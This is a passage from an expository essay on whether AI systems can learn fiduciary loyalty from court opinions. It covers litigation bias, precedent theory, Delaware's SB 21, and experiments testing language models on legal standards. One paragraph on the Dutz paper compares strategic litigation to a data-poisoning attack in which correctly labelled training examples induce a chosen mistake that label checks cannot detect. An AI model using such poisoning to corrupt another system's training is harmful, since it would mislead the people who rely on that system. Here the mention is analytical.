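Mergers are public and involve a lot of money, and lawyers can earn large fees by challenging them, so they may draw many lawsuits even if directors are no more disloyal then than at other times. In most of the acquisition cases that Thompson and Thomas studied, plaintiffs filed the first suits within days of the announcement. A small group of law firms filed over three-quarters of the cases. Only 16 of 83 separate derivative suits concerned improper financial records or a failure to supervise. A system trained on the resulting opinions would therefore have much more material about selling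 companies than about looking after them from day to day.

Shareholders won money mostly when a controlling shareholder was buying out the others on poor terms. Thompson and Thomas took this as a sign that the merits of a claim mattered. Cornerstone Research's *M&A Litigation Settlements in the Delaware Court of Chancery*, which covers 2012 to 2024, likewise reports that many settled cases included allegations about a controlling stockholder. Class settlements are public because a judge has to approve them, but they needn't include an explanation of what loyalty required.

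The number of cases also depends on what lawyers can earn. In 2015 Delaware made merger suits harder to win and legal fees harder to collect. Cain, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *The Shifting Tides of Merger Litigation*, found that the first effects were fewer suits, more dismissals and smaller fees. A drop in complaints therefore does not by itself show that directors have become more loyal.

### What a defendant's win means

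Nay's format labels an action by the court's verdict, but labeling a defendant's conduct "positive" whenever the defendant wins can be a mistake. The American law professor Melvin Eisenberg explained why in a 1993 article. He distinguished a standard of conduct, which sets out how people should act, from a standard of review, which courts use to decide whether to hold them liable. The two often coincide. For example, a driver should take reasonable care, and is liable for a crash if he didn't. In company law, however, the two standards frequently differ.

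Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors without a conflict of interest acted in good faith and on adequate information. In Delaware, a shareholder who sues directors for carelessness generally has to prove gross negligence. Judges are wary of second-guessing business decisions, partly because a failed decision looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. A board that carelessly approves the purchase of a factory in one afternoon may therefore fall short of the care it owes and still win in court.

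When a deal involves a serious conflict of interest, Delaware courts may apply a much stricter test called entire fairness. The defendants then normally have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. The same factory purchase might survive under the business judgment rule but fail this test if the seller controlled the company. The verdict depends on which test the court used as well as on what the directors did.

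Judges also write many opinions before anyone has proved anything. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a suit at the outset, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the judge lets the suit continue, the opinion may describe in detail a scheme that never happened. *The Importance of Being Dismissive* (Hamermesh and Wachter, 2015) defends early rulings as an efficient way to end weak suits and identify strong ones, which the parties can then settle without paying for a trial. If they do settle, the only opinion in a strong case may be one in which the judge assumed the facts.

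Defendants can win at this stage for reasons that don't settle whether they behaved well. A shareholder of nCino, a software company, complained that the company had overpaid for a business in the portfolio of its alleged controlling shareholder. A&O Shearman's *M&A and Corporate Governance Litigation* reports that the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in December 2023 for "failure to plead demand futility", meaning that the shareholder had not alleged enough to show that asking the board to sue would be pointless. The ruling doesn't establish that nCino paid a fair price. A "positive" label would be as misleading here as in the Fort Howard buyout, where the defendants won even though the judge criticised the chief executive's conduct.

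### Cases chosen to shape the law

Some people go to court mainly to change the law for everyone else. The lawyers in *Brown v. Board of Education* brought a case about segregated schools to undermine racial segregation much more widely. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this practice. In the model, a high court decides every case by a fixed rule, and the lower courts learn their own rule from its past decisions. A litigator who knows how both work chooses which cases to bring to the high court.

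In the simplest version, each case is a point on a line, and a lower court copies the decision in the nearest precedent. Suppose the line measures how much a fiduciary told the beneficiary before taking an opportunity, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the high court would excuse anyone who scores at least 50. In the two cases it has decided so far, a fiduciary at 10 lost and one at 90 won. Lower courts therefore start excusing fiduciaries at 50, halfway between the two, which happens to match the high court's own cutoff.

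Then a trade association of advisers pays for the appeal of a fiduciary at exactly 50, who wins, and the halfway point moves to 30. Although every decision in the record is correct, the lower courts have learned the wrong rule from them and now excuse everyone between 30 and 50, all of whom the high court would have held liable.

A litigant can even gain from a ruling it disagrees with. For example, a bank might face lower courts that have no precedents to follow and find for every beneficiary. The bank wants nearly all these claims to fail, except a few that it doesn't mind paying. If the high court would reject only those few, the bank can bring one of them up for decision. The high court rejects that claim, though the bank thinks it should succeed, and the lower courts then follow the precedent and reject all the others too.

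Dutz and colleagues also studied cases with many relevant facts, where the lower court separates wins from losses with the straight boundary that leaves the widest margin on each side. If the litigator can get the lower courts to adopt a rule, two well-chosen cases are enough. But the litigator's preferred rule has to resemble the high court's to some extent, and existing precedents must not contradict it. The result also assumes that the litigator can bring any set of facts, whereas a real lawyer has to find a client with those facts.

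Dutz and colleagues caution that we may not be able to learn anything about real American courts from such a simple model. Human judges read the reasons as well as the result, and might notice that the adviser at 50 had only just won. A system trained on labelled outcomes would be more like the lower courts in the model. The paper compares strategic litigation to an attack on AI systems in which someone adds correctly labelled examples to the training data to cause a particular mistake. Checking the corpus for false entries would not reveal the problem, because every label would be correct. A large trust company could distort the record in a similar way, without planning any lawsuits, by settling the cases it expected to lose and appealing the ones it expected to win.

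### Opinions that are no longer law

Opinions stay in the databases after the law has changed. A recent example concerns deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, who may be able to set a price that favours himself. Delaware's courts applied the lenient business judgment rule to such deals only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had approved them, among other conditions. Richards, Layton & Finger's *The Surprising Chances of Prevailing* (2025) notes that controlled companies found these conditions hard to meet. Rulings such as *In re Match Group* (2024) then extended entire fairness review to more of their deals.

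Some companies considered moving their legal home to another state. On 25 March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which many people saw as an attempt to win them back, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). Under the law, approval by either the committee or the other shareholders is enough, except in deals that take a company private, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains. A court can't block a qualifying deal or award damages over it.

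In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 on 27 February 2026, as Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) reports. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* sets out the two questions before the court: whether the legislature had unlawfully taken away part of the Court of Chancery's power to give equitable remedies, and whether it had unlawfully eliminated claims that arose before the law passed. The court found no violation of the state constitution on either point.

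The *Match* opinion is still in the record, and it doesn't mention SB 21 because the statute passed a year later. A careful lawyer would check whether the law had changed, but a system that learned from the opinions alone would find years of decisions under the old law and very few under the new one. The system also couldn't use a deal's date to tell which law applies, since SB 21 can protect deals made before it passed.

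It is also unclear how much SB 21 changed the duty of loyalty itself. The law limits what courts can do about a conflicted deal, which in Eisenberg's terms is a matter of review. A controlling shareholder who gets a committee's approval for a bad price has arguably still been disloyal. A developer labelling that deal "positive" would have to decide whether the label meant that the shareholder had acted loyally or only that nobody could successfully sue him.

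## How far a standard can be inferred from decided cases

Many different standards fit any finite list of decisions, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The problem would remain even if a developer filled every gap in the court reports and corrected every misleading label, because the corpus would still be finite.

### Counting the standards that fit

Suppose that only five facts can matter when a fiduciary makes a private profit: the beneficiary consented, the fiduciary was honest, the beneficiary gained too, the beneficiary couldn't have taken the opportunity, and the fiduciary risked his own money. Each fact is either present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases. If we treat a standard as a list of who wins each case, there are 2³² possible standards, or about 4.3 billion.

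Every decided case with a new combination of facts halves the number of lists that fit the record. After five such cases, about 134 million are left. For any combination that courts haven't decided, the fiduciary wins under exactly half of the remaining lists. The record by itself therefore gives no reason to expect either result, even when courts have decided 31 of the 32 combinations.

Nobody reasons this way, because most of the lists are absurd. Under some of them, a dishonest trustee keeps his profit while an honest one in the same position loses it. A sensible reader would reject any list in which an extra fact in the fiduciary's favour turns a win into a loss. Rejecting these leaves only 7,581 lists before anyone has read a case. It also makes each case more informative. If a fiduciary loses with four of the five facts in his favour, anyone with only some of those four loses as well.

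But the assumption comes from a view about which facts count in a fiduciary's favour, not from the cases. Judges disagree about this, as Lord Russell and Lord Leggatt did about honesty.

### Facts or arguments

Lawyers have a related dispute about which part of a past case binds later courts. They call that part the *ratio decidendi*, the reason for deciding. The rest is *obiter dicta*, remarks made in passing, which later courts may ignore. *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) compares two old views of how to find the binding part. Lord Halsbury (1907) found it in the judge's arguments, while Arthur Goodhart (1930) found it in the facts together with the outcome, since many judges give little or no reasoning.

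The choice affects how widely *Regal* applies. On Halsbury's view, later courts must accept Lord Russell's argument that a director's honesty is irrelevant when he profits from his position, and the argument extends easily to solicitors and bankers. On Goodhart's view, they start from four directors who bought shares in their company's subsidiary without the company's consent, and must decide whether, for example, a solicitor advising a family trust is similar enough to those directors. Goodhart counted only the facts that the court had treated as material, so even on his view a list of events would not be enough.

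Valvoda and colleagues tested whether the facts or the arguments of past cases better predict the outcomes of later ones. They used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states and sets out facts and arguments under separate headings. They trained and tested language models on 9,585 cases that cited others in the collection, to predict which of 30 Articles of human rights law the court would find violated. One model read only the facts of the new case. A second also read the facts and outcomes of the cited cases, and a third read their arguments and outcomes instead.

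They measured the benefit in nats. A nat is a unit of information, like a bit but based on natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2. Learning that an event of probability *p* has happened provides −ln *p* nats, so the result of a fair coin toss provides ln 2, or about 0.69. With only the new case's facts, the uncertainty about the outcome was 2.99 nats. Adding the facts of the cited cases reduced it to 2.81, and adding their arguments reduced it to 2.68. The facts were therefore worth 0.18 nats and the arguments 0.31. (The paper's abstract gives 0.38 for the arguments, which doesn't match its own results.)

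This favours Halsbury, but neither source helped much. The arguments removed about 10% of the uncertainty that remained after reading the new case, and the facts about 6%. One likely reason is that the models processed at most 512 tokens, or word fragments, from the new case and another 512 from the cited cases, while many judgments run to dozens of pages. Current models can read far more, so a repeat of the experiment might find a larger benefit.

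The results also varied by right. For freedom of expression, the arguments removed 20% of the uncertainty and the facts 2%. For freedom of assembly, the facts removed 24% and the arguments removed none. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges rely on matching facts when a right is too hard to define for a settled legal test, though they had too few cases on each Article to be sure. If they are right, facts may matter more in the unsettled parts of fiduciary law than they did in the overall results.

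Prediction is also different from legal authority. A judge's arguments might help a model predict the next result because they reveal what sort of claimant the court sympathises with, but that sympathy is not legally binding.

### When one case decides another

The philosopher John Horty developed a more exact account of precedent. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) describes two versions of it. The *reason model* gives weight to the reason the earlier court stated. The *result model*, which is close to Goodhart's view, uses only the facts and who won.

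Both describe a dispute as a set of factors, meaning facts that favour one side or the other. A past case consists of its factors, its winner, and the factors the court gave as its reason. On the reason model, a court that decides a case ranks its stated reason above all the loser's factors combined. Later courts may rule as they like, as long as they don't reverse a ranking already in the record.

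Suppose an uncle who is trustee for his niece learns from the trust's papers that a company is undervalued. He buys some of its shares for himself and tells her, but doesn't ask for her consent. The trust already owns shares in the company, so it gains when the price rises, and it had no money to buy more. One factor favours the niece, *information*, because her uncle used what he learned as trustee. Two factors favour the uncle, *gain* and *no funds*.

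Here are three possible past cases. In each one the beneficiary won, and the court gave *information* as its only reason.

| Past case | Factors for the beneficiary | Factors for the trustee | Must the niece win now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | information | gain, no funds, legal advice | Yes |
| B | information | gain | No |
| C | information, secrecy | gain, no funds | On the reason model only |

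If A is the only precedent, the niece must win. The court in A ranked *information* above *gain*, *no funds* and *legal advice* combined, and only two of those three factors support her uncle.

If B is the only precedent, a new court can decide either way. The court in B never had to weigh *no funds*, so the new court can find for the uncle because the trust couldn't have bought the shares. It can't find for him on *gain* alone, since that would reverse the ranking in B. It can also extend B and find for the niece.

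The reason model and the result model treat case C differently. The trustee in C hid his purchase, but the court said it was relying on *information* alone. Under the reason model, *information* therefore outranks *gain* and *no funds*, and the niece wins. Under the result model, a court must follow an earlier case only when the new one is at least as strong for the side that won. The niece's case is weaker than C because her uncle hid nothing, so the court may decide either way.

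Later courts can also narrow a precedent by reinterpreting it. A judge who wants to help the uncle might say that C really depended on both *information* and *secrecy*. The House of Lords similarly narrowed old cases that protected employers when one worker injured another, limiting them to workers engaged in the same activity. Mullins proves that if courts may always do this, the stated reason no longer constrains anyone and the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. He would treat such rereadings as a limited kind of overruling and restrict when courts may use them.

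Horty's models also assume that past cases are consistent with each other. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) drops that assumption. In its worked example, three earlier cases govern the same new dispute, and the plaintiff won two of them while the defendant won the third. The paper adds each court's rank and the order of the decisions to identify and discard cases overruled by a court with the power to do so, and cases decided in ignorance of a binding precedent. A developer would need to attach this information to every opinion in a corpus.

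The list of factors is harder to get right. Someone has to draw it up before either model can run, and court reports don't mention everything. If the judge in B thought the trust's lack of money too unimportant to write down, B looks like an open precedent when it should have settled the niece's case. Mullins also warns against treating a missing factor as a point for the other side. For example, a bribe helps prove that a company stole a trade secret, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help prove that it didn't.

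### Between the precedents and beyond them

Horty's models show that B leaves the question open, but not which answer is more likely to be right. *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) gives the next judge a way to estimate that. Its example is police searches, but the mathematics works equally well for a trustee who neglects the trust's investments.

Let *p* be the number of years he leaves them without a review. Each value of *p* has a legal outcome, a number that is positive if his conduct was prudent and negative if it wasn't. A case is clear if its outcome is far from zero. As *p* changes, the outcome follows a random path called Brownian motion, so similar cases tend to have similar outcomes, but small differences in the facts can still change the outcome unexpectedly. The quantity σ² measures how much the outcome tends to vary as *p* changes. Lower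 courts see the facts of every case but know the outcomes only of cases that a higher court has heard.

The higher court has heard two cases. Two years without a review had an outcome of +3, which is comfortably prudent, and six years had an outcome of −1, which is narrowly imprudent. A lower court now has a trustee who waited four years. Between precedents at *l* and *r*, the expected outcome lies on the straight line joining them, so here it is halfway between +3 and −1, or +1. The variance, which measures the uncertainty around that estimate, is

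(*p* − *l*)(*r* − *p*)σ² / (*r* − *l*)

With σ² = 1, this is 2 × 2 / 4 = 1, so the court should find for the trustee. The true outcome is normally distributed around +1 with a standard deviation of 1, so there is about a 16% chance that it is below zero and the ruling is wrong.

Callander and Clark prove that a lower court does best by weighing the nearest precedent on each side and ignoring all the others. The court needs no general theory of prudence to do this. Lawyers do something similar when they argue by analogy from the closest cases.

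A case beyond the last precedent has a precedent on only one side, so the variance becomes (*p* − *r*)σ², which grows without limit as the case gets further from that precedent. Estimating the outcome requires starting from the last precedent and applying a trend, which is a theory of how the outcome changes as the facts become more extreme. Callander and Clark assume that courts already know the trend and that it is negative. The table compares having no trend with an average fall of 0.5 a year.

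| Years without a review | Variance | Expected outcome, no trend | Chance of a wrong ruling | Expected outcome, falling 0.5 a year | Chance of a wrong ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | −1 | 31% | −3 | 7% |
| 22 | 16 | −1 | 40% | −9 | 1% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such quantities for fiduciary law. The "no trend" figures look absurd because ignoring the investments for 22 years is obviously worse than ignoring them for six, but that judgment depends on a theory of how neglect matters. The theory makes the 22-year case easier than the 10-year one, when it would otherwise be harder.

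A court could try to estimate the trend from the cases themselves. The two precedents suggest a fall of 1 a year, with a standard error of 0.5, and more widely spaced precedents would give a better estimate. This works only if the trend continues beyond the precedents, as it probably does for years of neglect. The trend might not continue for the number of clients an adviser takes on, because every past case concerned a human with limited hours. A court can infer little about an AI system with five million clients from the fact that a person with 5,000 would neglect most of them.

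New decisions shrink the gaps. If the higher court heard the four-year case and confirmed an outcome of +1, the variance for a three-year case would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. The most useful case for it to hear is almost never the closest call or the most unusual one. If Priest and Klein are right that trials tend to be close calls, litigants may not be bringing courts the most useful cases. In this model, people can learn a new outcome only when the higher court hears the case, so without that court the gaps would remain.

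The model leaves out some of the difficulty. Real disputes differ in dozens of ways, not just the one in the model, so a new case will often lie outside the range of past cases in at least one respect. Callander and Clark also assume that every case has a right outcome for the higher court to discover. If Hart was right about the toy car, some cases have no right outcome until somebody chooses one. Finally, the judges in the model all agree on what they are looking for, but judges deciding what loyalty means don't all agree.

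### Several theories of loyalty

A court could use a good theory of loyalty to decide disputes that precedent doesn't cover, but lawyers hold several different theories. Galoob and Leib's *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* (2018) divides them by whether they treat legal loyalty as deeply connected to ordinary loyalty.

Moralists think fiduciary loyalty has a moral basis, and like to cite Cardozo's sentence about honor in *Meinhard*. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two American scholars who apply economics to law, wrote that fiduciary duties "have no moral footing". They see loyalty as a term the law supplies when the parties to a contract haven't written their own, and think judges should supply what the parties would have agreed to. In *Bray v Ford*, Lord Herschell also denied that the rule against fiduciaries profiting rests on morality. He thought courts impose it because human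 nature makes temptation dangerous. Other writers reduce loyalty to two bans, on unauthorised profits and on conflicts of interest. Galoob and Leib think loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates.

All of these theories condemn the uncle who secretly buys the house from his niece's trust, because he betrays her, no sensible family would have agreed to it, and he breaks both bans. Most of them can also explain *Boardman*, where the solicitor made money for the trust but lacked informed consent, though some need extra argument to do so. The case fits Lord Herschell's view well. A contract theorist can argue that the parties would have wanted a flat ban because it is cheap to enforce, and a moralist can argue that an honourable man would have asked first.

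The theories give different answers when the facts are new. Suppose an investment app asks customers to tick a box accepting that the app will favour its maker's own funds. A contract theorist may say that the customers have agreed to different terms, so steering them into those funds isn't disloyal. A moralist may say that an adviser who knowingly recommends worse funds is disloyal whatever the customer ticked. Garton escaped liability in *Regal* because the board consented, but that doesn't settle this case, since the board knew exactly what it was agreeing to and the app's customers may not.

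Another example is an AI adviser that chooses the same investments as a loyal human would, but only because its training rewarded high customer ratings. It has done nothing wrong under the theory of the two bans, because it takes no profit and has no outside interest. It might still fall short under Galoob and Leib's theory, in which loyalty depends on how a fiduciary's reasoning is connected to her actions and whether her commitment to the beneficiary is too flimsy. Past cases seldom force a choice between these theories, because a person who reasons disloyally usually acts disloyally too.

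*Item Software v Fassihi*, an English case that Galoob and Leib discuss, comes closer than most. Fassihi was a director of a company that sold another firm's software. He urged a fellow director to drive a hard bargain with the supplier, which may well have been good advice. At the same time, he was secretly urging the supplier to end the relationship so that he could take over the business. Galoob and Leib think he was plainly disloyal in the ordinary sense, but his breach of the legal duty is, in their view, less obvious.

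Judges who agree on a theory can still disagree on the result. In *Jordan v Duff & Phelps*, an employee who owned shares in his firm resigned to take another job and sold the shares back to the firm, which hadn't told him about an upcoming merger. Easterbrook, by then a judge, wrote the majority opinion. He asked what the parties would have bargained for and concluded that the firm had owed the employee fiduciary duties and broken them. Judge Richard Posner dissented, using the same method to reach the opposite result.

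### What the reasons add

One fair objection is that neither lawyers nor language models learn loyalty from verdicts alone. A corpus of cases also contains reasons and dissents, and developers can add centuries of commentary. In *Keech*, for example, the order to hand over the lease doesn't show why the trustee's honesty made no difference, but Lord King's worry about renewals helps explain it.

In *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (2026), Capps gives a way to work out how much a precedent and its reasons should change a reader's mind. Judges often extend a case by analogy to disputes that its holding doesn't cover. Capps argues that they do this because respecting a precedent takes more than accepting its holding. A judge must also ask what else she would believe if she were really convinced that the holding was true.

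He illustrates this with a judge who doubts that people can sue officials directly under the US Bill of Rights. She considers the Fourth Amendment, on searches, and the Third, on housing soldiers in private homes. She gives a 10% chance that both allow such suits, 5% that only the Fourth does, 5% that only the Third does, and 80% that neither does. The Supreme Court then holds, as it did in *Bivens* (1971), that the Fourth does. She rules out the two possibilities in which it doesn't, and scales up the remaining 10% and 5% to 67% and 33%. Her estimate that the Third Amendment allows such suits has risen from 15% to 67%, although the Court didn't rule on that amendment.

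Capps then adds *Egbert*, a 2022 decision that refused to allow suits under the First Amendment for retaliation against speech. That result lowers the judge's estimate for the Third Amendment to 20%. On one reading of the opinion, the Court also reasoned that judges shouldn't recognise new kinds of suit when Congress could create them. If she also accepts this reasoning, her estimate falls close to zero, so the Court's reasons give her information that the result alone doesn't.

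The calculation depends heavily on how much weight a precedent gets. Capps considers a milder rule, under which the judge treats a holding as probably true instead of certain. The judge's estimate for the Third Amendment after *Bivens* is then 41% instead of 67%, so she should dismiss the suit she would otherwise have let continue. Capps doubts that American courts follow this milder rule. But a language model has no built-in rule that holdings are certain, so the weight it gives them would depend on its training.

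The reader's starting beliefs, or priors, matter even more. Capps takes his example from two Supreme Court cases about corporate spending on elections. In the earlier one, the Court had upheld a ban on corporations' advertisements for or against candidates. The later one concerned advertisements that mentioned a candidate while discussing a political issue. Capps imagines two groups of judges who begin with these beliefs about what the Constitution protects:

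| What the Constitution protects | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of advertisement | 70% | 8% |
| Only those for or against candidates | 10% | 10% |
| Only those about issues | 12% | 12% |
| Neither kind | 8% | 70% |

The earlier case rules out the top two rows. The first group is left with 12 against 8, and so gives a 60% chance that the Constitution protects advertisements about issues. The second group is left with 12 against 70, or about 15%. The two groups apply the same method to the same precedent in good faith and reach opposite results. Capps made up the percentages, but he thinks something like this may explain why judges who sincerely follow precedent still divide along political lines.

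*Rukhadze* could also be read in two ways. A reader who thinks loyalty is mainly about deterrence will see it as further support for making honest fiduciaries give up their profits. Someone who thinks loyalty is about betrayal can treat it as a case about three disloyal men, and excuse a later fiduciary who, like Boardman, acted honestly. Lord Briggs and Lord Leggatt were close to these two positions.

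Commentators have priors too, so adding commentary doesn't remove the problem. Galoob and Leib report that moralists take the moral language in fiduciary opinions as evidence of what the law requires, while their opponents dismiss it as rhetoric. Adding Cardozo's opinion to a corpus therefore won't settle their disagreement. Dissents show which alternatives a judge found plausible, but it is hard to predict which dissents will matter later, as Lord Upjohn's in *Boardman* did.

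A developer could have a system follow whatever view most judges or scholars hold. This might be a sensible policy, but the opinions don't show that it is the right one, and counting published views gives extra weight to people who publish a lot.

Priors matter less as related decisions accumulate. If courts had ruled on fifty kinds of election advertisement, Capps's two groups would probably give similar estimates for the fifty-first, provided neither had ruled out an answer at the start. A system can therefore infer the duty of loyalty with some confidence where courts have decided many similar disputes, such as those over trustees buying trust property for themselves, but it has much less evidence where the fiduciary is software.

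Capps's theory also responds to the legal realists, who think precedents rarely determine a single result. Brian Leiter, who defends realism today, argues that the law does little to limit which similarities between cases a judge treats as relevant. Capps replies that a precedent can determine one answer given a judge's other beliefs. Both could be right if each judge has a single best answer but those answers differ between judges.

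This reply assumes that everyone knows what proposition the precedent stands for. Capps sets that question aside but suspects it is the more serious problem. It certainly is for *Boardman*, where a reader has to decide whether the case bans profits, conflicts of interest, or both before any updating can begin.

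## How well language models apply fiduciary and other legal standards

One can test whether a language model has learned loyalty from past cases by describing a situation to it and comparing its answer with a court's, as Nay did in January 2023. The models he used are several generations old, so his scores are weak evidence about current systems. His method still matters because anyone who trains or tests a system on court opinions has to make the same choices he did.

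### Nay's experiment

Fastcase, a legal data company, supplied more than 18,000 opinions from US federal district courts and state courts, all dated 2018 to 2022 and mentioning a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed fiduciary duties most extensively. He then used text-davinci-003, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to break each opinion into steps, each with a situation, an action and the court's view of the action (positive, negative or unsure). The model also reviewed its own output, and Nay dropped the opinions where its confidence in the result was low. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

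Nay then hid the court's view and asked three models to predict it from the situation and the action. He scored only the steps labelled positive or negative. The two labels were about equally common, so a model that always answered "positive" would have been right about half the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model was more confident |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | gave no confidence scores |
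| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 81% |

Curie's score may mean that the model did not understand the task, rather than that it had fiduciary law backwards. The models could also answer "unsure", which never counted as correct, so guessing at random among the three answers would have scored only 33%.

Nay expected models to understand legal standards better as their general abilities improved, and law exam results partly support this. In spring 2025 a group of law professors gave OpenAI's o3 their final exams, and it earned grades from A+ to B. A year later GPT-5.5 got two A+s and one B+, and the rest of its grades were in the A range, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors thought performance might have plateaued, but they graded the models on the same curve as their students, and a model that already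 gets A+s has little room to show improvement. OpenAI has also released stronger models since then.

### What the labels recorded

In Nay's test, text-davinci-003 had the best score, but it had also generated the questions and the answer key. It selected the facts for each step, described them, and labeled what the court had thought. Part of its five-point lead over text-davinci-002 could come from this, because a model may be better at interpreting its own descriptions than another model would be. Paralegals were still checking the labels when Nay published his results.

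Nay's example concerns M&T Bank, which added six of its own funds to its employees' retirement plan. He prints all six steps that the model extracted from the opinion, and in the last one the model states an allegation as fact. The situation is that plaintiffs allege a failure to monitor the plan's investments, but the action is "M&T Bank failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and the court's view is "negative".

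The steps also mention a "putative" class, meaning a group of plaintiffs the court hasn't yet approved, which suggests the lawsuit was at an early stage. If the judge was only deciding whether to dismiss the claims, "negative" means the bank would have breached its duty if it had done what the plaintiffs alleged.

The wording of the questions also gives away the answer. Someone who knows no fiduciary law could guess how a court would view a bank that "failed to monitor" its investments or offered its employees "expensive, poor-performing" funds. The model wrote these descriptions after reading the opinion, so they repeat criticism made by the court or the plaintiffs. A harder test would state how often the bank's committee met, which funds it compared and what each one cost. The model being tested would then have to decide whether the bank's conduct was good enough, which is the main part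 of applying a standard.

A developer could fix these problems by having lawyers write neutral descriptions and record the stage each case had reached. Without those corrections, the 78% score reflects both some knowledge of fiduciary duty and an ability to notice disapproving language.

### GPT-4o and a war-crimes appeal

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago avoided these labels by reusing experiments designed for human judges, which let them compare a model's decisions with those of people who had read the same case papers.

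*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016) describes the first experiment. US federal judges each spent 55 minutes on an appeal in a war-crimes case, adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The four versions of the case papers varied whether a fairly weak precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic in legally irrelevant ways. The judges responded more to the defendant than to the precedent, while the law students who took part responded more to the precedent.

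In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, it followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Posner and Saran tried various prompts, but none made it behave more like a human judge. Other leading models also behaved like the students.

GPT-4o and the judges still agreed most of the time. In three of the four versions, according to *Judge AI*, the proportions of convictions they upheld differed by 3, 4 and 16 percentage points. In the fourth version, the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, and the judges did so much less often. Oddly, the judges were more likely to uphold a sympathetic defendant's conviction when the precedent pointed towards reversal than when it supported the conviction.

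That oddity may be due to chance. Posner and Saran count 31 judges, and the abstract of the original experiment gives 32, so each version had about eight. If one judge had decided differently, the result for that version would have changed by about 12 percentage points.

### GPT-5 and a choice of law

The second experiment is more relevant to fiduciary duties because it compared a rule with a standard. A car accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and a judge in a third state had to decide which of the two states' laws applied. Judges told they sat in Wyoming had to apply a rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Those told they sat in South Dakota had to apply a standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

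Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide the case, and varied which party was more sympathetic. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted under the same title, they reported some bias in favour of plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard, and noted that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule anyway.

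In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct answer every time under both the rule and the standard. The judges were correct 52% of the time overall. They did better under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also correct every time, but some other models were not.

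The judges' score of 52% is about what they would have got by tossing a coin. With only 61 judges, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, but even the top of that range is far below GPT-5's score. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, who normally have clerks to research a technical question like this and more than 50 minutes to think about it. Posner and Saran also call the question "humdrum". Still, the result refutes any general claim that language models can't apply a legal test reliably. At least on a question with a settled answer, GPT-5 applied one much more reliably than experienced judges working alone.

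### When consistency is a merit

GPT-5's perfect score under the standard depends on what counts as an error. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, as the original experiment did. Posner and Saran accept that this may be too harsh where the law is a standard, because a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using the discretion the standard gives her.

Consistency is valuable in much of fiduciary law. A trustee who wants to buy a house from the trust should get the same answer whichever judge hears the case, and he should be able to learn it before he buys. A model that applies strict rules like the one in *Keech* even when the defendant is sympathetic is doing what Lord King wanted.

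Other parts of fiduciary law require a judge to respond to the details. Setting an allowance like the one in *Boardman*, for example, depends on facts that also make most people sympathise with the fiduciary, such as how much effort he made and how much the trust gained from it. Both experiments used sympathetic details that had no legal relevance, so a model could only gain by ignoring them. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-5 would notice a sympathetic detail that mattered legally.

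Consistent mistakes are also harder to detect. When judges misapply a standard, they tend to disagree with each other, which gives someone a reason to appeal. A single model that misapplied the duty of prudence could give five million clients the same wrong advice, and checking that advice for inconsistencies would not reveal the mistake.

Posner is not sure that the models' strictness is a strength. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students are strict in the same way and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models have learned the "official story" in judicial opinions, that judges follow only the law, when judges' actual decisions also reflect experience and social context. Posner and Saran had also considered the explanation that developers train models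 to respect the rule of law.

If Posner is right that judicial opinions give an official story rather than the real reasons for a decision, a model trained on them learns more about how judges justify decisions than about how they make them. It's debatable how much this should concern a beneficiary, who might prefer an adviser that follows the official version of loyalty to one that has picked up the unofficial habits of busy judges. But those habits include softening a rule when it produces a bad result, and the beneficiary would lose that too.

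### Answers that change with the wording

GPT-5 read one set of papers in which the experimenters had changed a few details. The result doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have given the same answers if someone had described the accident in different words.

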